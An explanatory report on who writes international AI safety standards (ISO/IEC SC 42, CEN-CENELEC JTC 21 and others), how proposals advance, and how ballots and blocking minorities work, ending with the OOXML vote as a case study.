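# Who sets international AI safety standards, and who can block them

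## What AI safety standards are and which bodies write them

A standard is a published document of agreed requirements, methods or definitions. Shipping containers, bank cards and sheets of paper all follow standards. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. An AI safety standard is one meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Most AI safety standards with international reach come from committees in which national standards organisations, companies and sometimes governments negotiate the text over several years.

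The most prominent example is ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva-based bodies whose members are national standards organisations, published it in December 2023. It is a management system standard, so its requirements apply almost entirely to the organisation that builds or uses AI, rather than to the model. The standard, titled *Information technology* (ISO/IEC, 2023), requires top management to adopt a written AI policy, assign responsibility for it and supply the resources. The organisation must identify its AI risks, set criteria for which risks are acceptable, treat the risks it finds, and assess how its systems could affect individuals and societies. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct any problems the audits find.

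The organisation decides nearly everything else. It decides what the management system covers and writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers could both conform while one accepts a risk that the other rejects. An annex lists controls, meaning measures that maintain or change a risk, but the organisation may leave any of them out if it records a justification. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes". ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), a summary for buyers, presents the standard as a way to manage risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

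The wording is this loose because the same text has to suit a hospital, a bank and a developer of large models. Auditors and customers can still hold a firm to the risk criteria it has written down. But an auditor who certifies a company against ISO/IEC 42001 confirms that it has and uses a system for managing risk, not that its model is safe.

### Procedures, test methods and limits

AI safety standards, like those for cars, come in three kinds. Procedures set out what a developer should do and record, much as car makers have procedures for controlling quality in the factory. Test methods specify how to measure a system, just as crash-test methods specify how a laboratory crashes a car into a barrier. Limits set a level that a system must not exceed, like the caps on exhaust emissions.

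Many AI standards set out procedures. SC 42, a subcommittee that ISO and IEC run jointly, is responsible for ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) describes the eight documents the subcommittee published between October 2024 and September 2025. Going by those descriptions, none of the eight sets a limit. Three of them give guidance on assessing the impact of an AI system, requirements for firms that audit AI management systems, and a framework for governing data quality. Another three set out ways to measure data quality, reduce unwanted bias, and explain a model's outputs. The remaining two survey the environmental effects and the benefits of AI.

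Test methods exist for older kinds of machine learning, such as ways to assess a neural network's robustness, but those for generative AI (which produces text or images) are only now being developed. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) reports that Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 in April 2026. The proposed standard would cover benchmarking (scoring a system on a fixed set of tasks) and red teaming (attacking a system to find its failures). The agency calls it the first international standard of its kind. The field is still unsettled, and seven months earlier SC 42 had tentatively assigned the same number to a project on testing systems that keep learning while in use, which it expected to be at least five years away.

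A test method does not set a pass mark. Suppose red teamers get past one model's safeguards in 3 attempts out of 100 and another's in 8. A shared method makes the two figures comparable, but deciding whether either is a failure requires a limit. International AI standards contain almost no such limits. The nearest candidate comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with how often protective equipment may fail. In April 2023, SC 42 agreed to open a ballot on requirements for functional safety and AI systems (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024), and in its 2025 plan it expects to publish them within three years. This work covers AI in and around safety equipment, so it would not limit how much help a chatbot may give to someone planning an attack.

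### The bodies

*AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, estimates that hundreds of private organisations write standards for information technology. Only a small number of them work on AI, and the table lists the five that matter most here. The members of ISO, IEC and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, one for each country. A national body can be a state agency, like China's, or a private non-profit organisation, like ANSI in the United States.

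| Body | Members | Who votes | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology | National bodies from around the world | National bodies, one vote each | None of its own; a law or contract has to take the standard up |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the AI committee of two European standards organisations | National bodies of 34 countries | National bodies, with weighted votes in the final ballot | Members must adopt European standards as national ones; some gain legal force through the European Commission |
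| ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute | Companies, public authorities, associations and research bodies | Members on most documents; national bodies on European standards | Voluntary, with the same route to legal force in the EU |
| ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency | States, with companies and universities in lesser classes of membership | States; companies share in approving purely technical texts | Recommendations, which bind only where national law adopts them |
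| IEEE, a professional association of engineers | Individuals and organisations | Individuals or organisations, depending on the project | Voluntary |

The five bodies overlap. ISO lists ETSI, IEEE and the ITU among the organisations in liaison with SC 42, so they can read its documents and contribute to its work but cannot vote. One body may also adopt another's standard. In March 2026 CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, and the national bodies of all 34 countries had until September 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Companies remain free to ignore the standard.

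The ITU and IEEE run their own AI programmes. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) groups the agency's AI work under three pillars, one of which is standards and policy. ITU's *AI for Good 2026* reports that the agency used its 2026 summit to launch a group on identity and trust for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. IEEE marks some of its AI standards committee's projects as "Entity" projects, in which organisations take part instead of individual engineers. A large company can therefore have its own vote in IEEE, while in SC 42 it has to work through a national body.

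SC 42 has the broadest membership and programme in AI standards, and it has grown quickly. Its participating members (P-members) are national bodies that take an active part in the committee and must vote. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 P-members and 16 observers, with 6 standards published and 22 in preparation. By September 2025 the committee itself counted 49 P-members and 26 observers, with 40 documents published and 61 projects active, 17 of them new that year. More than 800 experts take part, and a third of the member countries are developing nations.

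Fewer countries attend SC 42's meetings than its membership list suggests. The Singaporean hosts of the April 2026 plenary expected a little over 35 national bodies, about half of the 75 listed. AI also remains a small part of the output of the parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) reports more than 3,600 published standards across information technology, and SC 42's 40 make up about one per cent of them.

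### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Legislators can cite a standard in a statute, either by requiring conformity or by accepting it as sufficient evidence that a company has met a more general duty. The EU uses its harmonised standards in the second way. The ICC favours citation because it spares governments from writing technical detail that would differ from country to country. This also suits its members, which are businesses that would rather satisfy one international text than many national ones. The ICC's paper concedes that standards often grow out of the needs of AI developers and deployers, not those of regulators. A parliament that cites a standard therefore takes its technical detail from a committee in which the regulated companies may have done the drafting.

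Buyers can make a voluntary standard compulsory in practice without any new law. A ministry can require conformity in its tenders, and if it is a large enough customer, suppliers will conform across their whole business. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Artificial Intelligence April Updates* (2026), a bulletin from the office that follows Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies, covers a Chinese AI standard that is formally voluntary. A Chinese standards institute has announced pilot assessments against it in software, internet services, finance and the defence industry. SESEC warns European firms that state-affiliated and large private customers in China may soon ask for such an assessment, which would make conformity a practical condition of selling there. It bases this forecast on what happened with earlier voluntary standards in China.

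Private contracts can make a standard binding on a smaller scale. A bank that buys an AI service can write ISO/IEC 42001 into the agreement, so that a supplier who fails to follow it is in breach of contract. Insurers can refuse cover, or charge more for it, when a client does not follow a given standard, as property insurers have long done with sprinklers and locks.

Trade law pushes governments towards international standards in particular. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member state writing mandatory technical rules for products must use any relevant international standard that exists or is nearly complete as a basis for them. The exception is when the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. Under Article 2.5, a rule that serves such an aim and follows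 the international standard is presumed, unless shown otherwise, not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

The obligation has been enforced. European law once reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. Peru exported another species and complained that an international food standard allowed the name for both. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Peru. It held that the complaining state had to show that the international standard would serve Europe's aims, and that Peru had done so. It also accepted that a text can count as an international standard even if the body that issued it did not adopt it by consensus.

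How far this applies to AI is less certain. The agreement covers goods, but most people use advanced AI as an internet service, which falls mainly under a separate treaty with weaker language on standards. The Appellate Body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because it had too few judges, so a state that loses a dispute can leave the case unresolved by appealing. Article 2.4 also does not apply where no international standard exists, and ISO and IEC currently have almost no standards that a government could be accused of departing from if it capped what AI models may do. If SC 42 published a weak limit, a government that wanted a stricter one would have to explain why.

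### Three kinds of veto

The power to stop a standard takes several forms. One is a **formal veto**, a rule under which one party's objection stops a decision, however many others are in favour. For example, the lease for a block of flats might forbid any change to the facade without the freeholder's consent.

Suppose next that a new roof needs the votes of three quarters of the owners, or fifteen of the twenty. Any six owners can defeat the plan by voting against it. Six is the **blocking minority**, the smallest number of voters who can together stop a decision. An owner who wants to block the roof therefore needs five others to vote against it too.

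Suppose the owners in a block of flats vote nineteen to one to have an electrician inspect every flat, but the owner who voted against it refuses to let the electrician in. The lease gives her no veto, yet the inspection of the whole building cannot go ahead without access to her flat. She has a **practical veto**, the power to make a decision unworkable by withholding something it needs.

Standards bodies mostly aim for consensus, which in ISO and IEC means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues. Consensus does not require unanimity, so no member has a formal veto. For example, the minutes of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) record that at Versailles in October 2024 the committee backed a nine-month extension for a project on classifying AI methods, despite an objection from the United Kingdom. Members would press an objection to the substance of a standard much harder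 than one to an extension. To stop a text by voting, however, an objector would still need enough allies to form a blocking minority, and the required size of that minority varies by body and drafting stage.

Blocking a standard in practice requires no allies and often no seat on the committee. A government can decline to adopt the finished standard, or the few engineers who understand a technique can stay away from the drafting. A developer can also refuse to let outside testers examine a model before release, which prevents them from using a published red-teaming method on it.

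## Who puts a standard on the agenda and who drafts it

Before anyone can vote on an international AI standard, someone has to propose it and several countries have to provide people to write it. Those who take part early gain an advantage, because latecomers have to argue against existing wording.

### From idea to first draft

ISO and IEC committees follow a common rulebook, the Directives. JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, also has its own supplement covering the points where its procedure differs (ISO/IEC 2024, foreword).

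Many ideas begin as a preliminary work item, which lets a committee explore a subject without committing to a standard. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record six such items from a week of meetings in Seoul in April 2024. The items covered subjects including guidelines for auditing AI management systems, the removal of identifying details from training data, and labels stating facts about an AI system's trustworthiness. SC 42's working groups, the groups of experts that write the texts, had recommended all six. SC 42 endorsed a named editor for each and told its committee manager to call for experts.

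The formal request to start a standard is called a new work item proposal. It can come from a national body, the committee's own secretariat, another ISO or IEC committee, some of the organisations in liaison with the committee, or the management of ISO or IEC. A company or university cannot make a proposal itself, so it has to persuade its national body or a liaison organisation to make one. The proposer fills in a form with a title, a scope and a justification, usually attaches a draft or an outline, and names someone to lead the project.

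The P-members then vote by correspondence, normally over twelve weeks. In Seoul, SC 42 asked for four of these ballots, three of twelve weeks and one of eight. All four proposals came with a working group's recommendation, a nominated editor and a drafting group, so the working groups had largely settled who would do the work before the countries voted on whether to begin it.

Under the general rule in the Directives, a proposal needs approval from two thirds of the P-members voting yes or no. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those in favour must also promise to take part and name an expert. In smaller committees, four are enough. Where JTC 1's supplement differs from these figures, the supplement applies.

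If all 49 of SC 42's P-members voted yes or no, 33 would have to approve a proposal, and 17 could defeat it. Abstentions do not count, so if 19 members abstained, 20 votes in favour would carry the proposal and 11 against would defeat it. The Directives encourage a national body to abstain when it has no expert input or its own stakeholders disagree. Many countries may be in that position on a new technical subject, which would leave the decision to the few that employ specialists.

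A decision to open a ballot is easier to win. Under an older edition of the ISO/IEC rules, committee decisions by default need only a simple majority of the P-members voting. In Seoul the United States objected to a second ballot on guidance for "lightweight" AI systems, but SC 42 went ahead with it. The US could still vote no in that ballot. However, once a document is out for ballot, the same edition forbids formal discussion of it at meetings and forbids national bodies from circulating their positions through the committee's official channels, so the US would have had to persuade other members elsewhere.

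### The people who hold the text

Four offices matter between the proposal and the first full draft: the secretariat, the chair, the working group's convenor and the project editor.

A national body provides each committee's secretariat, and for SC 42 it is the American body, ANSI. ANSI's committee manager circulates documents, prepares agendas, opens ballots and calls for experts. The secretariat must serve the whole committee, while a separate delegation argues for the American position. The secretariat also nominates the chair, whom the parent committee must approve. ANSI therefore has some influence over who runs SC 42 and how smoothly it runs, but it cannot start or stop a project. The manager opened the Seoul ballots, for example, on the committee's instructions.

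The chair has to judge whether the committee has reached consensus by deciding whether an objection is sustained and whether the issue is substantial. If the chair declares consensus too quickly, a national body can appeal.

Convenors lead the working groups. The experts in these groups come from national bodies and liaison organisations but speak for themselves, and they normally settle points by discussion instead of voting. A convenor can influence the result by deciding how long the group spends on each comment. SC 42 put some limits on this in Seoul, when it told convenors of comment resolution meetings to give national bodies at least four weeks to respond to any matter that needed their response but that the meeting had not considered.

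The project editor prepares the drafts and works the group's decisions into them. The editor cannot overrule the group, but the editor's wording stays in place if nobody objects, and an expert who dislikes a paragraph usually has to write a better one and win support for it. The Directives also favour those who take part early. They ask national bodies to state their technical positions at an early stage, and they discourage substantial new comments at meetings because other delegations then have no time to consult at home.

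No single country supplied most of the project editors at the Seoul meeting. Resolutions 310 to 335 name twelve: two each from India and South Korea, one each from China, France, Germany, Japan, Uganda, the United Kingdom and the United States, and one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The United States ran the secretariat, but its only editor was to share a project with the Chinese editor, on measuring how well AI systems perform tasks such as classification. One meeting is a small sample, and a count of editors gives a glossary the same weight as a set of safety requirements.

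### How a topic fails without a vote against it

Suppose a national body proposes a standard that would cap how much help a chatbot may give to someone making a pathogen. Thirty P-members vote in favour and none against, but only four of them name an expert to work on it. The proposal fails because at least five had to name one.

This could easily happen with the most serious AI risks. Few people know how to measure whether a model helps someone build a weapon, and many of them work for AI developers or public testing institutes. If those employers don't let them take part, a national body may have nobody to nominate. A national body has to give reasons for voting against a proposal, but it doesn't have to explain approving one without sending an expert.

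More often, nobody proposes a limit on what an AI system may do. Judging by their titles, none of the six preliminary items from Seoul would set one. This is unsurprising, because guidelines for auditors are useful to many companies, whereas a limit would create work and legal risk for the firms whose engineers would have to help write it. A government that wants a limit can propose one through its national body, but if that body is private, the government may first have to win over its member companies.

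Work can also lapse or be delayed after a committee has accepted it. Under ISO's general rules, a preliminary item is deleted if it has not become a proposal within three years. At Seoul, SC 42 reset the timetables of four projects to 36 months. It also planned to publish its functional safety requirements, its closest thing to a limit, by April 2026, but its 2025 plan still allowed up to three more years.

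Another committee may also claim the subject. SC 7, the subcommittee for software engineering, proposed a standard on testing machine-learning systems, ISO/IEC 29119-16. In a resolution, SC 42 noted significant overlap with a specification already under way and preferred that the project "not move forward". If it did, SC 42 wanted it assigned to a working group led jointly by the two subcommittees. The concern about duplication was reasonable, since two conflicting test methods would make results harder to compare. But the resolution also shows that a proposal can meet resistance from a committee that supports its aim and wants to keep the work.

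The European Commission can also put European standards on the agenda by formally requesting them for a law, but a request does not guarantee quick drafting. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was concerned about delays to the standards it had requested for the EU's AI Act.

### Singapore's proposal on testing generative AI

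Singapore, a city-state with one vote in SC 42, put the testing of generative AI on the committee's agenda by proposing ISO/IEC 42119-8. The subject is one of the most closely watched in the committee.

IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), a trade magazine article, reports that the proposed standard builds on two tools from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA launched the first, the AI Verify toolkit, in 2022. It originally combined technical tests of older machine-learning models, for properties such as fairness and robustness, with checks on a company's procedures. IMDA later produced the second, a starter kit for testing the safety and reliability of applications built on large language models.

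A common testing method is meant to make results reproducible and comparable between organisations and countries. For red teaming, it would have to specify many details that testers now choose for themselves, including how many attempts to allow, which tools testers may use and what counts as a harmful answer. Suppose one laboratory gives its testers a single attempt at each harmful request, and another gives them fifty attempts and software that rewrites failed prompts. The second laboratory will probably report more failures even if both test the same model.

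Those choices are technical, but they also affect how safe a product appears. Most models will look safer under a method that allows one attempt per request than under one that allows fifty. Whoever writes the first draft will set the defaults. Experience with the starter kit should help Singapore's experts here, but that kit deals with finished applications, such as a bank's customer service chatbot. Testing a powerful model for dangerous abilities before its release requires other skills and much closer access.

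SC 42 considered the proposal at its plenary in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026. More than 250 experts attended, including delegations from China, the United Kingdom and the United States. IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, the government agency that oversees the country's standards work, hosted the meeting and ran workshops alongside it, some for other South-East Asian states. Hosting let Singapore's officials explain the project in person to the people who would advise their national bodies on it, though it gave Singapore no extra vote.

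At the time of the plenary, the text was still a proposed standard, with years of review and several ballots ahead. On the 36-month timetable that SC 42 set in Seoul for other projects, work that began in April 2026 would finish in April 2029. By then, the models the experts first designed the tests for would be several generations old. A standard that describes how to design and report a test would stay useful longer than one that lists particular prompts.

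### Who takes part

SC 42's published count of its experts does not show how many work for companies that sell AI. The fullest debate about this has been in Europe, over JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the AI Act.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's oversight of JTC 21. The group described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name the clients they represent. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests in the committee.

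The Commission responded by citing a March 2025 survey in which a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness asked the committee's experts, among other things, which interests they represented. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts.

This is weak evidence against the complaint. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many experts had answered or how large each of the four groups was, and the full results are on a platform that requires a personal login. "Independents" could include consultants whose clients include technology companies. A headcount also gives the same weight to someone who attends every drafting session and someone who seldom appears. But the complaint's claim is also hard to check, because the Commission has no official statistics on the experts'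 employers and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each person.

Large companies do not simply dominate the leadership posts. Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs the inclusiveness task group. ANEC, the consumer group, has experts in every working group. ECOS, the environmental organisation, appears mostly to follow the work from a distance.

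#### The case for company experts

The Commission argues that companies should be central to the process because they have much of the specialist knowledge needed to turn a legal duty into a technical specification, and because they are the main users of the finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI providers from JTC 21 altogether.

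A red-teaming standard written by people who had never attacked a model would probably fail in use, which is a good reason to involve companies in drafting. It is a weaker reason to let them decide what level of risk is acceptable, because an engineer's skill at measuring a danger gives her no special authority over how much of it the public should bear. It does not justify keeping drafters' affiliations secret, since a developer's employee could disclose hers and continue drafting.

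The Commission defended confidentiality on other grounds. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It added that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards.

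Corporate Europe Observatory had already tried to obtain some of these documents. In May 2025 it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that Small Business Standards leads. The responsible department replied in August that it did not hold them. Its officials attend JTC 21 meetings, and some can log in to the committee's folders, but CEN and CENELEC keep the documents on their own platform. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to review the refusal, although it could have.

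The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied with the Commission's account of transparency. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, she accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors JTC 21 and its efforts at inclusiveness. But she noted that the Court had left open whether the public interest also covers minutes, agendas and lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

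The inquiry led Anjinho to ask the Commission on 27 November 2026 to improve the transparency of the organisations that write the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply.

The dispute now concerns a text with legal effect. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission has cited its first harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management systems. The working group that covers this subject is the one whose minutes Corporate Europe Observatory had tried to obtain.

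#### The cost of a seat

Taking part requires staff time, travel and often a membership fee to the national body. A standard may take three years, and SC 42 holds two week-long plenaries a year, so an expert who attends them all spends about 30 working days in plenaries, plus time for working group meetings and drafting. A large developer can pay someone to do this as a job, but a small charity may have to give up other work to take part.

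The EU helps four organisations with these costs. In an average year, Small Business Standards receives €1.65 million, ANEC €1.37 million, ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation €366,000. This money covers standards of every kind, from toys to machinery, so only part of it can go to AI. A Commission evaluation published in June 2025 found that EU funding offsets most of the four organisations' costs, but that they still struggle with the length and expense of the process and with a shortage of people who understand standardisation.

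The same expense makes it harder for poorer countries to help draft standards in SC 42. As P-members they have the same vote as the United States, and voting takes little work, but drafting requires specialists who can spare months. ISO encourages "twinning", in which an experienced national body helps a less experienced one build its skills, and the Directives call for online meetings where possible.

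Such countries do sometimes lead projects. In Seoul, SC 42 appointed Barbara Ritah Atim of Uganda to edit a technical report on examples of people and machines working as teams. Technical reports inform readers and impose no requirements, so her appointment is weak evidence of how much influence poorer countries have over safety requirements.

### American and Chinese strategies

The United States leaves most of this work to the private sector. A national committee of companies, universities and public agencies sets the American position in SC 42 through ANSI, and federal agencies cannot dictate the result. A 1995 law directs these agencies to use standards from private bodies where practical and to help develop those standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, coordinates the agencies and publishes technical work that experts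 can take into international committees.

This arrangement gives the American delegation access to people who build and test the most advanced models. But a standard that would benefit the public can go unwritten if no company wants it, because the government cannot order private engineers to draft it. The US government has nonetheless become more openly strategic, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for American action against Chinese influence in international standards bodies.

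The Chinese state coordinates the country's participation in international standards, and a 2021 national plan made a larger role in them an official aim. The state can choose a subject and assign research institutes to it, and some local governments have paid companies that lead work on international standards. When nobody proposes a topic, officials can therefore find a sponsor and an expert for it.

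However well Beijing organises its experts, China still needs allies, because it has one vote in SC 42 and can supply only one of the five commitments that a new project needs. The United States faces the same limits. The two countries sometimes work together, as their shared project in Seoul shows. Chinese companies also have their own commercial interests, which may differ from the government's.

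Chinese experts may have gained influence in Europe by being first to draft ISO/IEC 5259-4, which gives organisations a process for managing the quality of the data they use for analytics and machine learning. According to a November 2026 report, Europe has adopted the standard. If so, it would have the same voluntary standing there as ISO/IEC 42001. It would have force under the AI Act only if the Commission separately decided so, and the Commission has already judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management. Experts from other countries could amend the drafts of ISO/IEC 5259-4, and SC 42's members had to approve the result, but European companies that chose to follow it would still be organising their data work around a process that Chinese experts led in designing.

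## How many votes it takes to block a standard

Once a working group has finished its draft, the countries in SC 42 comment on it and national bodies around the world vote on it. If all 49 of SC 42's P-members vote and no other country does, 13 votes against the draft will block it. That number changes with abstentions and with votes from countries outside the committee.

In a letter to its members, ISO (2026) announced that a single edition of the Directives would replace the previous edition and its supplements, including JTC 1's, on 5 October 2026. The new edition keeps the voting tests that JTC 1 already used but shortens several deadlines, which helps anyone trying to stop a draft by delaying it. For example, a preliminary work item now lapses after two years instead of three.

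### From committee draft to publication

The committee manager first circulates the text as a committee draft, normally for eight weeks. Countries send comments but do not vote, and the committee has to respond to every comment. Its leaders then propose discussing the draft at a meeting, circulating a revised version, or moving on to a ballot. If two P-members disagree with either of the last two options, the draft must go to a meeting, so a country with one ally can slow it down.

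The draft moves on when the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if "an important part of the concerned interests" maintains it, and the committee's leaders decide case by case which interests those are. They must try in good faith to resolve such opposition but do not have to succeed. The new ISO/IEC Directives state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". If the chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, approval by two thirds of the P-members voting can be enough.

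The next stage is the enquiry ballot, a twelve-week vote open to every national body, whether or not it belongs to the committee. Each country has one vote, even if different organisations represent it in ISO and IEC. A country cannot make its approval conditional on changes. If it wants a paragraph removed, it has to vote no, or vote yes and submit a comment that the committee may not act on.

A draft has to pass two tests:

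- **The two-thirds test:** at least two thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour.
- **The quarter test:** no more than a quarter of all the votes cast, by P-members and other countries together, are against.

Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count in either test. A national body that voted against a standard would risk having its vote excluded if it wrote only "our government opposes this standard", but its vote would count if it wrote "two laboratories using this method would get different results". If the national body and the committee's leaders cannot agree on whether a comment is technical, the dispute goes to the technical management board, which oversees the committees.

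Only P-members of the committee responsible for the draft count in the two-thirds test. ISO/IEC's 2024 rules for JTC 1 specified P-members "of the committee". The 2026 rules omit those words, but nothing else in them suggests that other P-members count, and an older ISO voting guide also refers to the P-members of the committee or subcommittee that wrote the draft. So if a country belongs to JTC 1 but only observes SC 42, its vote on an SC 42 draft counts only in the quarter test.

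When two committees share a project, it matters which one leads. According to the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), ISO's technical management board clarified in 2026 that only the lead committee's P-members count in the two-thirds test. The other committee's P-members count in the quarter test. When SC 42 and the software engineering subcommittee disagree over who should lead a project on testing machine learning, the outcome therefore also affects which countries have more say in the ballot.

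A draft that passes the enquiry ballot and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If it needs changes, the committee normally makes them and holds a final ballot, which lasts six weeks and uses the same two tests. Nobody may change the technical content further.

If a draft fails a ballot, the committee can revise it and try again, cancel the project, or publish the text as a technical specification, a less settled kind of document that may still contain requirements. ISO and IEC have traditionally required approval from only two thirds of the P-members voting for a specification, with no quarter test. A group of countries just large enough to make a draft fail the quarter test may therefore block the standard but be unable to stop the committee from publishing much the same text as a specification.

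The new rules help objectors by setting a deadline. A project is automatically cancelled if it is not approved within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. A draft that fails a ballot in its third year may have too little time left for another attempt.

#### Appeals

A P-member that loses the argument can appeal within eight weeks. An appeal against SC 42 goes to JTC 1, then to the technical management boards of ISO and IEC, and finally to their governing councils. The P-member can argue that the committee broke the rules, or that its decision harms trade or "such public factors as safety, health or environment". An appeal about a draft must also raise a question of principle or concern content that could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC.

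A country could appeal against a weak AI standard on safety grounds, arguing, for example, that a testing method that tries each harmful request only once would make dangerous models look safe. But the P-members of JTC 1 would decide the appeal first, and many of them also sit in SC 42 and may have supported the draft. Work on the draft continues during an appeal, up to and including the final ballot, so an appeal can delay publication but not the vote.

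### The blocking minority

Suppose 30 P-members vote yes or no on a draft and no other country votes. Eight negative votes are enough to block it under the quarter test, because a quarter of 30 is 7.5. Failing the two-thirds test would take eleven, because ten is exactly a third.

Approvals from outside the committee raise that number, but only until they reach a third of the P-member votes. Suppose P-members cast *p* votes in total and other countries add *q* approvals. The objecting P-members then need more than (*p* + *q*)/4 votes to block the standard under the quarter test, or more than *p*/3 under the two-thirds test. The quarter test is stricter when *q* is less than *p*/3.

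When 30 P-members and ten other countries vote, it takes eleven objecting P-members to fail either test. Those eleven can still block the draft however many more countries approve it. If all of SC 42's P-members vote, the same calculation gives a blocking minority of 13 to 17.

| P-member votes | Approvals from other countries | Objectors needed to fail the quarter test | Objectors needed to fail the two-thirds test | Blocking minority |
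|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| 30 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 30 | 20 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| 49 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 13 |
| 49 | 10 | 15 | 17 | 15 |
| 49 | 26 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Countries outside the committee can also block a draft without any votes from its members. If all 49 P-members of SC 42 approved a text and 17 other countries voted against it, the negative votes would be 17 of 66, or just under 26 per cent, and the draft would fail. The 17 countries would not need to have sent an expert or a comment at any earlier stage, though each would have to give technical reasons with its vote.

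Both tests are easier to apply as ratios. There must be at least two approvals for every negative vote among P-members, and at least three among all voters. Under the second test, abstaining instead of approving can block a draft. Suppose SC 42's P-members vote 37 to 12 in favour, with no outside votes. The draft passes, because 37 is more than three times 12. If two of the 37 abstain instead, it fails by 35 to 12, even though no one else voted against it. Roughly, three voters abstaining instead of approving helps the objectors as much as one additional negative vote.

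#### One state, a region and a company

A single state therefore has little power in the ballot. China and the United States would each need at least 12 allies to block an SC 42 draft if every P-member voted. They would need fewer if many members abstained, since six votes against could block a draft if only 20 were cast.

Well over a dozen of SC 42's P-members are European, so they could block a standard if they voted together. They have a reason to care about the text, since CEN may later adopt it for all of Europe, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. But no ISO or IEC rule makes them vote as a bloc. Each takes its position from its own national committee, where local companies may disagree with companies in other countries. Developing countries make up a third of SC 42's membership, so they too could block a draft together, though they would find it harder to agree on a technical objection.

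A company has no vote in SC 42, but a multinational can join the national committee in every country where it has a subsidiary. Suppose a large AI developer sits on 15 of these committees and dislikes a draft standard on red teaming. Even if it persuades none of them to vote no, its objection may divide some of them enough that they abstain. If nine approvals became abstentions, opponents would need about three fewer votes to block the draft. The ballot results would show the nine abstentions but not the reasons for them.

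### OOXML: a ballot lost and then won

The best-known test of these rules concerned Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format behind Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. Microsoft wanted international recognition for the format, partly because some governments had begun to prefer open document standards when buying software. ISO and IEC had published a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006. Ecma International, an industry association that had adopted OOXML as its own standard, submitted the text, about 6,000 pages long, to JTC 1 through a "fast-track" procedure. This procedure skipped the committee draft and went directly to a ballot of the national bodies.

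The first ballot closed in September 2007, and OOXML failed both tests. Of the P-members of JTC 1, 17 approved it, 15 opposed it and 9 abstained. Approvals made up 53 per cent of the votes counted, short of the required two thirds. Among all countries, 51 approved and 18 opposed, so 26 per cent of the votes were negative, just over the limit of a quarter. If one opponent had abstained, the negative share would have been 17 of 68, exactly a quarter, and the draft would have passed that test.

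The draft would still have failed the two-thirds test by a wide margin, because 11 of the 32 P-members that voted could have blocked it and 15 voted against it. Countries that were not P-members favoured OOXML by 34 to 3. Their 37 votes were more than a third of the number P-members cast, so, as expected from the derivation, the two-thirds test was the easier one for objecting P-members to use to block the draft.

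The countries had sent thousands of comments with their votes. Ecma grouped the comments and proposed 1,027 responses, many of which changed the text. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to consider the responses. They had too little time to discuss most of them, so they settled those in a written ballot. Each country then had about a month to decide whether to change its original vote.

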